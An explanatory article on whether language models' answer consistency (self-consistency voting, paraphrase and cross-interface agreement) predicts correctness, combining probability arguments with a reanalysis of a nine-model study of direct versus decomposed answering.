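# Does answer consistency predict correctness in language models? The strength of the link across ways of reasoning

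## What is measured: consistency, correctness and the link between them

A large language model writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from candidates weighted by probability. Most systems leave some chance in that choice, so the same question can get different answers. Changing the wording of the question or the steps that lead to the answer can also change the answer. People who use these models often have no answer key, so they tend to trust an answer that the model gives every time. How far they should trust it depends on how closely consistency is linked to correctness. A model is consistent if its answers agree with one another. An answer is correct if it agrees with the facts, or in practice with the reference answer that the makers of a test wrote down. The share of answers that match the reference is the model's accuracy.

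In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to name the tallest building in the state where Yosemite National Park lies. The reference answer is the Wilshire Grand Center in Los Angeles, which the model gave when asked directly. When asked first for the state and then for its tallest building, the model correctly named California but incorrectly named Salesforce Tower.

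The table below shows other possible outcomes of asking the same question five times with each way of reasoning. The answers are invented, but each row shows a pattern that real models produce.

| Outcome | Asked outright | Asked in two steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent and right | Wilshire Grand Center, 5 times | Wilshire Grand Center, 5 times |
| Consistent and wrong | Salesforce Tower, 5 times | Salesforce Tower, 5 times |
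| Inconsistent, sometimes right | Wilshire Grand Center, 4 times; Salesforce Tower, once | Salesforce Tower, 5 times |
| Inconsistent and wrong | Salesforce Tower, 3 times; U.S. Bank Tower, twice | Transamerica Pyramid, 5 times |

Without the reference answer, five matching wrong answers can't be distinguished from five matching right ones. If a question has only one right answer, disagreement shows that at least one response is wrong, but not which one, and sometimes all of them are. When Madhwal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for the area of the most populous city in Punjab, it gave 159 km² when it answered directly and 1,772 km² when it worked in steps. Both were wrong, as the reference answer was 310 km².

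### Kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some researchers made up their own definition, some used a very broad one and some gave none.

The simplest kind of consistency is agreement over repeated samples of the same prompt. Interest in it began with a method for improving answers to word problems. In 2022 the usual approach was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, combined with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next piece of text. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the single greedy answer with 40 sampled ones and kept the most common, the majority answer, regardless of the reasoning behind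 it. In one of their examples, a 60-mile bike trip has a first stop after 20 miles and a second stop 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. PaLM-540B, a Google model, answered 40 under greedy decoding because it left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions set up the sum differently and both reached the right answer, 25. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, voting raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%.

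Wang and colleagues noted in passing that the percentage of samples agreeing with the majority answer was "highly correlated with accuracy" on GSM8K, and suggested that low agreement could be a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. For a single question, that percentage is the question's self-consistency. The models are now obsolete and the remark rested on one plot for one dataset, but much of the later work on agreement as a warning signal builds on it.

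*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later tightened the measure by counting an answer as consistent only if 15 further samples all mean the same as the greedy one. This lets the researchers isolate stable errors, the wrong answers that a model keeps repeating. Measured consistency also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by forcing the model to use words it would rarely produce otherwise.

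Agreement across rewordings is separate from agreement across repeated runs, because a model can give the same answer every time it sees one wording and still change its answer when the wording changes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses deterministic decoding to remove sampling noise, so any change in the answer comes from how the model handles the new wording. It reports accuracy on the original question alongside average accuracy over all its paraphrases. *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency* (2025) also distinguishes inconsistency due to randomness from inconsistency due to paraphrasing. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that only a minority of models consistently picked the same option across all paraphrases of a question.

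A larger change is to the reasoning interface, meaning the way someone makes a model reach an answer: in one step, by a given plan, by separate sub-questions, by code, or with a thinking mode on. Madhwal and colleagues compare three interfaces. Under Direct, the model answers in one step. Under Assistive, it receives a list of sub-questions and answers them all in a single response. Under Incremental, it receives each sub-question as a separate query, with earlier answers filled in where needed, and doesn't see the original question. The team checked every list of sub-questions by hand to ensure that answering each one correctly leads to the right final answer. Because the plan is sound, a conflict between interfaces points to missing knowledge or mistakes in carrying out the plan. Two interfaces have cross-interface agreement on a question when their final answers mean the same thing, and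 the consistency rate is the share of questions on which they agree. The same rate can be calculated for any two sets of answers from one model.

The last kind compares an answer with the model's own later judgement of it. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, have a model produce something with a given property and then ask the same model whether the property is there. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers the rewritten question. Some models fail to pick the option they have just made correct. *RankAlign* (2025) sets a broader requirement that answering and judging agree across all candidate answers, not only those the model produced.

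Let $p_G(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p_V(v=1 \mid x,y)$ the probability that it calls that answer valid. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a model as consistent with a set of beliefs about which answers are valid if it accepts, and gives a probability above zero to, exactly the answers in that set. These beliefs need not be true, so the intuition behind the work that more consistency should bring more accuracy doesn't follow from the definition and needs separate support.

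"Self-consistency" figures from two papers can measure unrelated things. Mancoridis and Hitzig also call their measure self-consistency, although it involves no voting. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the word for almost any required relation between a model's outputs, including resistance to flattery.

### When two answers count as the same

A program can compare option letters and plain numbers as strings. Free text needs a looser comparison, because "NYC" and "New York City" are the same answer. Tan and colleagues use a model trained to detect entailment and treat two answers as equivalent if each entails the other. Madhwal and colleagues use a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge with written rules. It ignores case and punctuation, accepts common aliases, and lets numbers differ by 5% or 0.5, whichever is larger, but dates must match exactly. Under those rules,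 GPT-5.1's answers about the first Starbucks were inconsistent, because it gave the date as 31 March 1971 when answering directly and 30 March when reasoning step by step.

The rules for sameness and for correctness do not fit together perfectly. If the reference answer is 100, then 96 and 104 are both right, yet they differ from each other by more than 5% and count as inconsistent. In the other direction, the sameness rules sometimes accept an incomplete list as equivalent to the full one, and the correctness rules have no such allowance, so two "identical" answers can receive different marks. Cases like these are probably rare, but some of the disagreement in any such study comes from the judge. (Gemini 2.5 Flash is also one of the nine models under test, which is not ideal.)

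Some of the agreement is also due to chance. Two random guesses on a four-option question match one time in four. Two wrong answers match one time in three if they are spread evenly over the wrong options, as *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) assumes when comparing pairs of models. An open question may have thousands of possible wrong answers, so two blind guesses almost never match. Real errors are less evenly spread. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) notes that raw agreement depends on both the answer space and how strongly the tempting wrong options attract the models, so it estimates chance agreement from the wrong answers that other models actually gave.

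The usual remedy is to subtract the agreement that chance would produce and rescale:

$$\text{adjusted agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Chance-corrected agreement is zero when agreement is no better than chance and one when it is perfect. An observed agreement of 70% becomes 0.4 on yes-or-no questions, where chance is one half, and 0.6 on four-option questions, where chance is a quarter. Raw agreement can also mislead when researchers check an automatic judge against people. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that if a model is right 70% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct without reading it will agree with accurate human graders 70% of the time.

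### The statistics

Two kinds of statistic describe the link between consistency and correctness. One is correlation, which applies to a set of points. Pearson's correlation, written $r$, measures how closely the points follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Spearman's does the same with ranks, so only the order matters. Four models with consistency rates of 20, 40, 60 and 90% and accuracies of 10, 20, 30 and 80% have a Spearman correlation of 1, because the order is identical, and a Pearson correlation of 0.95, because the points don't lie on a straight line.

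The remaining statistics treat agreement as a detector of errors on single questions. Suppose a model answers five questions, ten samples each.

| Question | Self-consistency | Majority answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.0 | right |
| B | 0.9 | right |
| C | 0.8 | wrong |
| D | 0.6 | right |
| E | 0.4 | wrong |

AUROC is the probability that the signal ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The three right and two wrong answers here make six right-wrong pairs. Self-consistency orders five of them correctly and one incorrectly, ranking C above D, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

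Abstention means withholding an answer because a signal suggests that it is wrong. A rule that withholds any answer with self-consistency below 0.7 would abstain on D and E. Precision is the share of withheld answers that are wrong, which here is one of two. Recall is the share of all wrong answers that the rule withholds, which is also one of two because it misses C. Changing the threshold trades precision against recall, whereas AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds.

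Calibration error measures how well the signal works as a probability. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. A, B and C have an average confidence of 0.9, but only two of the three are right, a gap of 0.23. D and E average 0.5 and one of the two is right, so their gap is zero and the overall calibration error is 0.14. A signal can rank answers perfectly and still be badly calibrated, for instance if every wrong answer scores 0.90 and every right one 0.95. Computing any of these numbers requires reference answers. Pres and colleagues treat calibration as a kind of consistency between a model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy, and concede that the model cannot work out that accuracy alone.

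### Between models and within one

In a between-model correlation, each point is a whole model, or a model on one dataset. It indicates whether the more consistent of two models is likely to be the more accurate. A user with a single answer needs the item-level link, which is how well agreement on one question predicts that the answer to that question is right. Madhwal and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.98 between accuracy and consistency, but these are between-model correlations, because each point is a model on a dataset.

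Either link, between models or within one, can be strong while the other is weak. If three models have accuracies of 40, 60 and 80% and consistency rates equal to their accuracies, the between-model correlation is perfect. But the best model could be right on 64 of the 80 questions where its direct answer agrees with a second one, and on 16 of the 20 where it does not. Its accuracy is then 80% in both groups, so agreement does not help the user pick out the right answers. The reverse can happen with two models that are each right on 70 questions out of 100, with all 70 right answers stable. In one model every wrong answer changes, which gives a consistency rate of 70%. In the other, ten wrong answers are also stable, which gives a rate of 80%. Agreement is a good signal of correctness within each model (an AUROC of 1 in the first and 0.83 in the second), but the two models have the same accuracy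 despite their different consistency rates.

Mancoridis and Hitzig found a split of this sort when they tested ten models on a catalogue of physician-confirmed medical mistakes. Models that agreed more with their own outputs repeated more of the mistakes, with a regression coefficient of 1.12. After controlling for each model's overall level, the coefficient fell to 0.15 with a standard error of 0.33, indistinguishable from zero. Their within-model comparison is across medical concepts rather than single questions, and ten models is a small sample, but the result shows that a pattern between models need not hold within any one of them.

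Some published consistency scores cannot test the link because correctness is already part of them. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) put 100 brainteasers to eight models several times each and defined consistency as the share of questions that a model gets right in every run. (Tang describes ten runs per question but also reports 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs.) This score can never exceed accuracy, so any correlation between the two is partly a result of the definition. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking has a consistency of 74.0% and an accuracy of 80.3%, and GPT-4o Mini has 24.0% and 39.7%. One of the brainteasers asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. GPT-4o scored 0% on that type of question, so it was wrong in every run. It presumably said to walk each time, which would make its answers perfectly consistent,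 but its score for consistency on Tang's measure is zero.

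## Why agreement should track correctness, and when it should not

Agreement is evidence of correctness when right answers coincide more often than wrong ones. Wang and colleagues based their voting method on the hypothesis that sound lines of reasoning, even when they differ, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones. Elementary probability shows what this hypothesis requires and where it fails.

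### Two independent answers

Suppose a question has one right answer and a model answers it twice, independently, with probability $a$ of being right each time. With probability $a^2$ both answers are right, and then they agree. With probability $(1-a)^2$ both are wrong, and then they agree only if they are the same wrong answer. The chance of that is the error collision, $c$. If exactly one answer is right, the two disagree. So

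$$P(\text{agree}) = a^2 + (1-a)^2c, \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2c}.$$

| Accuracy $a$ | Error collision $c$ | Answers agree | An agreed answer is right | Either answer is right if they differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 38% | 96% | 38% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 49% | 74% | 47% |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 14% | 65% | 24% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 48% | 19% | 41% |

If a model's wrong answers rarely match each other, agreement between two attempts is strong evidence of correctness, even when the model is poor. A model that is right 30% of the time is right 65% of the time when it gives the same answer twice. But if two wrong answers match four times in five, the same model is right on only 19% of the answers it repeats, and an answer that the second attempt contradicted is more likely to be correct.

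Agreement raises the chance of being right if $a^2 / P(\text{agree})$ is greater than $a$, which means that $a$ must exceed $a^2 + (1-a)^2c$. Subtracting $a^2$ from both sides and dividing by $1-a$ leaves

$$a > (1-a)c.$$

The left side is the chance that a second answer matches a right first answer, and the right side is the chance that it matches a wrong one. On a yes-or-no question only one answer is wrong, so $c$ is 1 and the model has to be right more than half the time. On a four-option question with evenly spread errors, $c$ is one third and accuracy only has to exceed 25%, the rate expected from blind guessing. A model that is right more than half the time always meets the condition. Agreement can mislead only where the model is usually wrong and often repeats the same mistake, and a warning would be most useful in those cases.

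If $c$ stays fixed, the same inequality determines whether consistency rises with accuracy across models. With $c$ at 0.8, the consistency rate falls as accuracy increases from zero to 44%, and then rises. This is why the models with 30% and 60% accuracy in the table have nearly the same consistency rate.

### From two answers to many

The classic argument that more matching answers are better evidence is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options and that each is right independently, with the same probability, above one half. The chance that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, about 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters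 is wrong about 98% of the time.

Independence is the doubtful assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence and ways of thinking. For example, a convincing witness who lies can mislead the whole jury. Repeated samples from a language model share even more than jurors do, since they come from the same weights, training data and prompt.

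The version of the theorem recommended in the encyclopedia assumes that votes are independent only when these common causes are held fixed, and that voters' competence can vary with them. Under this version, even a very large jury can be wrong. As the jury grows, its chance of being right approaches the share of cases in which the circumstances make each voter more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share in which they make both equally likely.

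Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, derives the same limit for language models that choose between two answers. Each question has its own probability $q$ that a call to the model gets it right, and calls are independent once $q$ is fixed. As calls accumulate, the majority vote becomes right on questions where $q$ is above one half and wrong where it is below. A model with $q = 0.7$ on 70% of questions and $q = 0.2$ on the rest is right 55% of the time with a single call and 70% with an unlimited vote. On the harder questions, however, voting lowers accuracy from 20% to zero. Self-consistency approaches 80% on these questions and 70% on the others, so the wrong answers are the more consistent ones.

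Varying difficulty changes the two-answer formula too. If $a$ is now the average of $q$ and $v$ its variance across questions, both answers are right with probability $a^2 + v$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)^2 + v$. With the same $c$ for every question,

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{a^2 + v}{a^2 + v + \left((1-a)^2 + v\right)c}.$$

In the extreme case, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so $v = a(1-a)$. If it also repeats the same wrong answer each time, it agrees with itself on every question and the formula returns $a$. Agreement then doesn't help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. Liu describes the general problem as "consistency is not correctness".

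### What repeated samples reveal

To win a vote, the right answer has to be the model's single most common answer. With more than two possible answers, it can win without a majority. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a right answer that appears in 20% of samples and still wins, because the wrong answers in the other 80% all differ. If the wrong answers are all identical, the right one needs more than half the samples.

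Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, describe voting as a way to estimate the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers. They call these probabilities the "true answer distribution", though the most probable answer can be wrong. As they drew more samples, the vote picked the model's most probable answer more often, and accuracy rose until it levelled off at what always choosing that answer would give.

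A bound in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) indicates how many samples are enough. If a question has $m$ possible answers and the most common one leads the runner-up by a margin $\gamma$, then $K$ independent samples return it with probability at least

$$1 - (m-1)e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

Suppose a model asked about the tallest building in Yosemite's state answers Salesforce Tower half the time and Wilshire Grand Center, the reference answer, 30% of the time, with three other towers sharing the rest. The margin between the top two answers is 0.2, so the most common answer among 200 samples will be Salesforce Tower with probability at least 93%, and among 400 samples with probability above 99.8%. The bound is loose, and for 40 samples it guarantees nothing. It does not depend on whether the most common answer is correct.

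Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the resulting limit on accuracy the modal ceiling, which is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. Coverage, the share of questions on which at least one sample is right, keeps rising as more samples are drawn. A program that checks answers, such as a test suite for code, can use a right answer even when it is rare, but a vote picks the most common answer. When that answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes the vote more likely to pick it.

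Temperature can move this ceiling because it changes the model's answer probabilities. Li and colleagues found that raising the temperature made single samples less accurate but usually made votes over many samples more accurate. These votes were often most accurate near a temperature of 1. With few samples, lower temperatures worked better because the winning answer emerged sooner.

### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

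Some of the link between consistency and accuracy needs no theory of how models err. Let two reasoning interfaces have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ on questions with one right answer each. The questions that at least one of them misses make up at most $(1-a_1) + (1-a_2)$ of the total, so both are right, and agree, on at least $a_1 + a_2 - 1$. The more accurate interface is also right on at least $|a_1 - a_2|$ of the questions where the other is wrong, and on those they must disagree. Therefore

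$$\max(0,\ a_1 + a_2 - 1) \le \text{agreement} \le 1 - |a_1 - a_2|.$$

These bounds hold whether or not the answers are independent. Interfaces with accuracies of 95% and 90% must agree on 85 to 95% of questions. With accuracies of 30% and 25%, they can agree on anything from none to 95%. An accurate model must therefore be consistent, so a plot of consistency against accuracy is informative mainly for inaccurate models, whose consistency can vary widely.

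The independent-answer formula also produces high correlations between accuracy and consistency across models, even if no model is able to distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't. For example, with an error collision of 0.1, three models with accuracies of 30, 60 and 90% have consistency rates of 14, 38 and 81%, which gives a Pearson correlation of 0.99. This makes the correlations of up to 0.98 that Madhwal and colleagues report less surprising.

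Independence does not explain why real models often fall close to the line where consistency equals accuracy. Under independence, a model with 60% accuracy and an error collision of 0.1 would have a consistency rate of 38%. A consistency rate of 60% would take large differences in difficulty between questions, with the model nearly always right on some and nearly always wrong on others.

### When disagreement equals error

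Researchers had already found such an equality in image classifiers. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of neural networks with the same design on the same labelled pictures, varying only random choices such as the starting weights or the order of the training data, and counted how often the two networks labelled new pictures differently. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, networks with different starting weights had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of pictures. For pairs whose training pictures also differed, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%. By the bounds above, two networks with a 33.7% error rate could have disagreed on anywhere from 0% to 67.4% of pictures.

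Their explanation is calibration. If a share $q of a great many such networks label a picture "cat" and the rest label it "dog", two networks drawn at random disagree on it with probability $2q(1-q)$. If the collection is calibrated, a share $q$ of all such pictures really are cats. A random network mislabels a cat with probability $1-q$ and a dog with probability $q$, so its error rate on these pictures is $q(1-q) + (1-q)q$, which is also $2q(1-q)$. The two rates match at every value of $q$, so they match overall. In effect, the true label is distributed like the prediction of one more network. Jiang and colleagues prove the equality for any number of classes, and show that when calibration is imperfect, the gap between average disagreement and average error can't exceed a suitably defined calibration error.

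This result is about averages and doesn't establish how strongly agreement predicts correctness on individual questions. If the consistency rate equals the accuracy $a$, and two answers are independent given the question, an agreed answer is right with probability $(a^2 + v)/a = a + v/a$, where $v$ is the variance in accuracy across questions. A model with 80% accuracy whose answers agree on 80 questions in 100 could be right on as few as 70 of those 80 or on all of them, depending on how unevenly difficulty is spread over the questions.

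Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. Disagreement is useful because it can be measured without labels, but checking that the networks are calibrated on new data requires labels, and anyone who has them can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof, in which the disagreement rate is the error that the model predicts for itself. On this view, the theorem shows little more than that the disagreement rate matches the true error rate when the model's prediction of its own error is accurate. Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about labels and added it to their paper as a caveat.

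One could avoid the circularity by assuming that calibration measured on old data carries over to new data. Kirsch and Gal tested this assumption with 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Calibration worsened as they included pictures on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse on a second dataset that mixed in pictures from another source. Yet error still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement, and the gap between the two levelled off. The objection therefore weakens the theorem's explanation of the pattern more than the evidence for the pattern itself. For a user without labels, the pattern may still hold on new data, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

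### What carries over to language models

Jiang and colleagues note that their theorem also covers repeated draws from a single calibrated network. If a language model's answer probabilities are calibrated, two samples from it would then disagree as often as one sample is wrong. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related condition in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 samples per question at a temperature of 1, grouped answers with the same meaning, and compared the share of samples in the largest group with how often that group's answer was right. The two matched well for base models, which have learned only to predict text, when the models answered trivia and mathematics questions in a word or a sentence. This held even for models with under a billion parameters.

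The proposed reason agreement should track correctness is that training penalizes a mismatch between the two. If a model gives its top answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, lowering the answer's probability would improve the model's predictions, so training should lower it. This requires that the model represent, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, and that training reward accurate probabilities.

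Most people use models that were further trained to follow instructions and please users, and many of these models were overconfident in the tests. In one family of models based on Mistral-7B, training on example responses left calibration fairly good, but later training on human preferences damaged it badly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning and found that accuracy rose by 3.7% on average and calibration error by 13.1%. When a model is overconfident, disagreement between its samples will tend to understate its error rate.

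Chain-of-thought prompting can instead make self-consistency understate a model's accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, Nakkiran and colleagues found that a base model's most common answer was almost always right but had only a weak lead over the others. A model that has to work out a solution cannot predict its final answer at the start, which removes one of the conditions for calibration.

Kirsch and Gal point out that calibration of the top answer alone is also not enough to make the disagreement rate equal the error rate. Suppose a model splits its samples 60 to 40 between two answers on every question, and the more common answer is right on 60% of questions, as calibration requires. Two samples disagree 48% of the time. If the less common answer is right whenever the other is wrong, a single sample is also wrong 48% of the time. If the less common answer is never right, a single sample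 is wrong 64% of the time, but the disagreement rate is still 48%. Temperature can also break the equality, because a model with no sampling noise gives the same answer every time, whatever its error rate.

The theorem applies even less directly to answers from two reasoning interfaces, because a direct answer and one built from sub-questions come from different distributions. Calibration under one interface doesn't guarantee that the disagreement rate between the two answers will equal either error rate. The bounds still apply, and so does the formula for independent answers, with $a_1a_2$ in place of $a^2$ and $(1-a_1)(1-a_2)$ in place of $(1-a)^2$. Changing the interface may make errors less alike, because the model takes different steps. But if both routes depend on a fact that the model gets wrong, they can give the same wrong answer.

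## Direct and decomposed answering: the correlation across nine models and six datasets

Only an experiment can show how often two methods of answering fail in the same way. In July 2026, Madhwal and colleagues published one that compared direct and decomposed answers from nine models.

The nine models answered from memory, without a search engine or documents. Three were small open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training): Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Three were larger open models: Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The other three were commercial systems: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1.

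The 1,433 questions all take several steps to answer, like the one about Yosemite. They come from six public datasets: Bamboogle (123 questions), CRAG (163), HotpotQA (274), MuSiQue (282), FRAMES (293) and Mintaka (298). Madhwal and colleagues began with 1,488 and removed 55, mostly because the answer could change over time, the wording was ambiguous or the plan did not lead to the answer. The datasets differ a lot in difficulty. Asked directly, GPT-5.1 was right on 86% of Mintaka questions but only 54% of MuSiQue questions, which the dataset's makers built by joining single-step ones.

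Each model answered each question once per interface. Eight of the nine used greedy decoding. GPT-5.1 has no temperature setting, so it ran on its defaults with medium reasoning effort. Some of its disagreements may therefore be sampling noise.

### One plan, three ways of carrying it out

Madhwal and colleagues illustrate the design with the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" The plan is to list the founding members, name their capitals and pick the northernmost. It is written as a short program, and each line holds a sub-question, the expected type of answer (such as a list or text) and placeholders for earlier answers.

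Under Direct, the model is given only the question. It is instructed to answer even if unsure, keep prose to a minimum and return a single line, which here should be "Germany".

Under Assistive, the model also gets the program and a few worked examples. If it gets the facts right, it would list the countries (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands), then their capitals (Brussels, Paris, Berlin, Rome, Luxembourg and Amsterdam), and finally the answer, Berlin. It already has the later steps in its prompt when it lists the countries.

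Under Incremental, the first query asks only for the founding members. The second contains the model's own list of countries and asks for their capitals. The third contains the list of capitals and asks which is northernmost, without mentioning the European Union. A final query gives the model the whole chain and asks it to answer the original question from the chain alone, which should turn "Berlin" into "Germany". If the first reply leaves out Germany, the third query will probably return Amsterdam, even if the model knows geography well.

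The example is ambiguous because "founding member" can be read in two ways. Six countries founded the EU's predecessor in the 1950s, and the northernmost of their capitals was Amsterdam, since West Germany's capital was then Bonn. Twelve countries were members when the EU itself was established in 1993, and on that reading the answer is Denmark. A model could know all of this and still give two different answers. The team's filter for ambiguous questions probably missed some others like it, so a few disagreements will be due to the question rather than gaps in the model's knowledge.

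### How the judge marks the answers

The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each answer as right or wrong using the question and the reference answer. It separately checks whether two answers agree, using the question and both answers but not the reference. Each time it returns a 1 or a 0 with a brief explanation. Including the reference in the agreement check could lead the judge to label two answers equivalent just because both looked right.

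The same judge still scores both accuracy and agreement. If it treats variant spellings of a name as different answers, both scores fall, and they fall most on datasets with many such names. This would raise the correlation, though probably not by much.

Agreement always involves the Direct answer. Madhwal and colleagues compare Direct with Assistive and Direct with Incremental, but not Assistive with Incremental.

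### The main result

Testing nine models on six datasets gives 54 points, each with an accuracy and an agreement rate. Madhwal and colleagues plot these points in groups by dataset difficulty and report Pearson correlations of up to 0.98. They find similarly strong correlations in every group when they replace Assistive with Incremental.

The rows below are a sample of their results, in percent. The last two columns give the share of questions on which the decomposed answer agreed with the Direct one.

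| Model and dataset | Direct accuracy | Assistive accuracy | Incremental accuracy | Assistive agreement | Incremental agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, FRAMES | 8.9 | 17.4 | 18.8 | 11.7 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B, Mintaka | 40.9 | 55.7 | 50.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, Bamboogle | 31.7 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 40.6 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, HotpotQA | 41.3 | 46.0 | 42.8 | 40.5 | 39.4 |
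| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Bamboogle | 83.7 | 75.6 | 80.5 | 78.0 | 83.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mintaka | 85.6 | 85.2 | 83.2 | 93.3 | 93.0 |
| GPT-5.1, MuSiQue | 53.9 | 54.3 | 46.1 | 64.9 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 65.0 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 81.6 | 82.8 |

(A separate table in the paper averages agreement over the models, and it does not match these detailed figures. It puts Assistive agreement on CRAG at 55.6%, whereas the nine models average 47.8%, and it includes a seventh dataset, FanOutQA. It may come from an earlier run, and the detailed figures are the ones to use.)

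Most points lie close to the diagonal, where agreement equals accuracy. Assistive agreement differs from Direct accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on average, and by more than 10 points in only six of the 54 cases. For the weaker models, the accuracies alone don't force the two figures to be this close. Llama 3.1 8B had accuracies of 8.9% and 17.4% on FRAMES, so its two sets of answers could have matched on anywhere from 0% to 91.5% of the questions, but they matched on 11.7%.

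Being near the diagonal doesn't mean that the agreed answers are the right ones. The agreement rate counts right answers that the second interface confirms, plus wrong answers that it repeats. Accuracy counts right answers that the second interface confirms, plus right answers that it contradicts. Therefore

$$\text{agreement} - \text{accuracy} = \text{repeated wrong answers} - \text{contradicted right answers},$$

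with each term as a share of all questions. A model sits on the diagonal whenever the two terms on the right are equal, whether they are both small or both large. For Mistral 7B on Mintaka they are fairly large. Assistive confirmed twice as many of its right answers as it contradicted, so about 14% of all questions had a right answer that Assistive contradicted and about 13% had a wrong answer that it repeated.

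The strongest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, lie above the diagonal on all six datasets. Their two answers agreed more often than they were right, by 9 points on average, compared with 3 points for the six open models. The widest gaps are on CRAG, where GPT-5.1's two answers agreed on 82% of questions and its Direct answer was right on 65%. GPT-5.1 therefore gave the same wrong answer both ways on at least 17% of the questions, which is at least a fifth of those where its answers agreed. The gap is too large to be noise from a sample of 163 questions.

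These percentages also limit the possible values of the error collision, which is how often a model's two answers match when both are wrong. On FRAMES, it was at most 16% for Llama 3.1 8B and at least 26% for GPT-5.1. On CRAG, it was at least 50% for GPT-5.1. So the stronger model made fewer errors, but a larger share of them stayed the same between direct and decomposed answering.

Some of the repeated errors on CRAG may come from faulty reference answers. Madhwal and colleagues kept questions whose answers never change or change slowly. If a reference answer is out of date, a model that gives the current answer both directly and by decomposition would count as consistently wrong. Madhwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to stable but incorrect predictions.

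### How far the mix of points explains the correlation

A high correlation is easy to get over 54 points that range from 9% to 86% accuracy. The commercial models cluster at the top right of the plot and most of the open ones at the bottom left, and two well-separated clusters produce a high correlation even if neither has a pattern inside it. Dataset difficulty also raises the correlation, because every model tends to be both more accurate and more consistent on easy questions.

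The published percentages are enough to recalculate the correlation between Direct accuracy and Assistive agreement for smaller groups.

| Points included | Pearson correlation |
| --- | --- |
| All 54 | 0.99 |
| Nine models on a single dataset | 0.98 or higher for every dataset |
| Six datasets for a single model | 0.93 or higher for every model |
| The three smallest models | 0.96 |
| The three commercial models | 0.92 |
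| The three commercial models, without CRAG | 0.96 |

The correlation holds across models on a fixed dataset and across datasets for a fixed model, so neither model differences nor dataset differences alone explain it. The three smallest models are especially informative because none exceeds 41% accuracy under Direct, and accuracy that low barely constrains their agreement rates. The correlation is lowest among the strongest models, and CRAG accounts for much of the drop.

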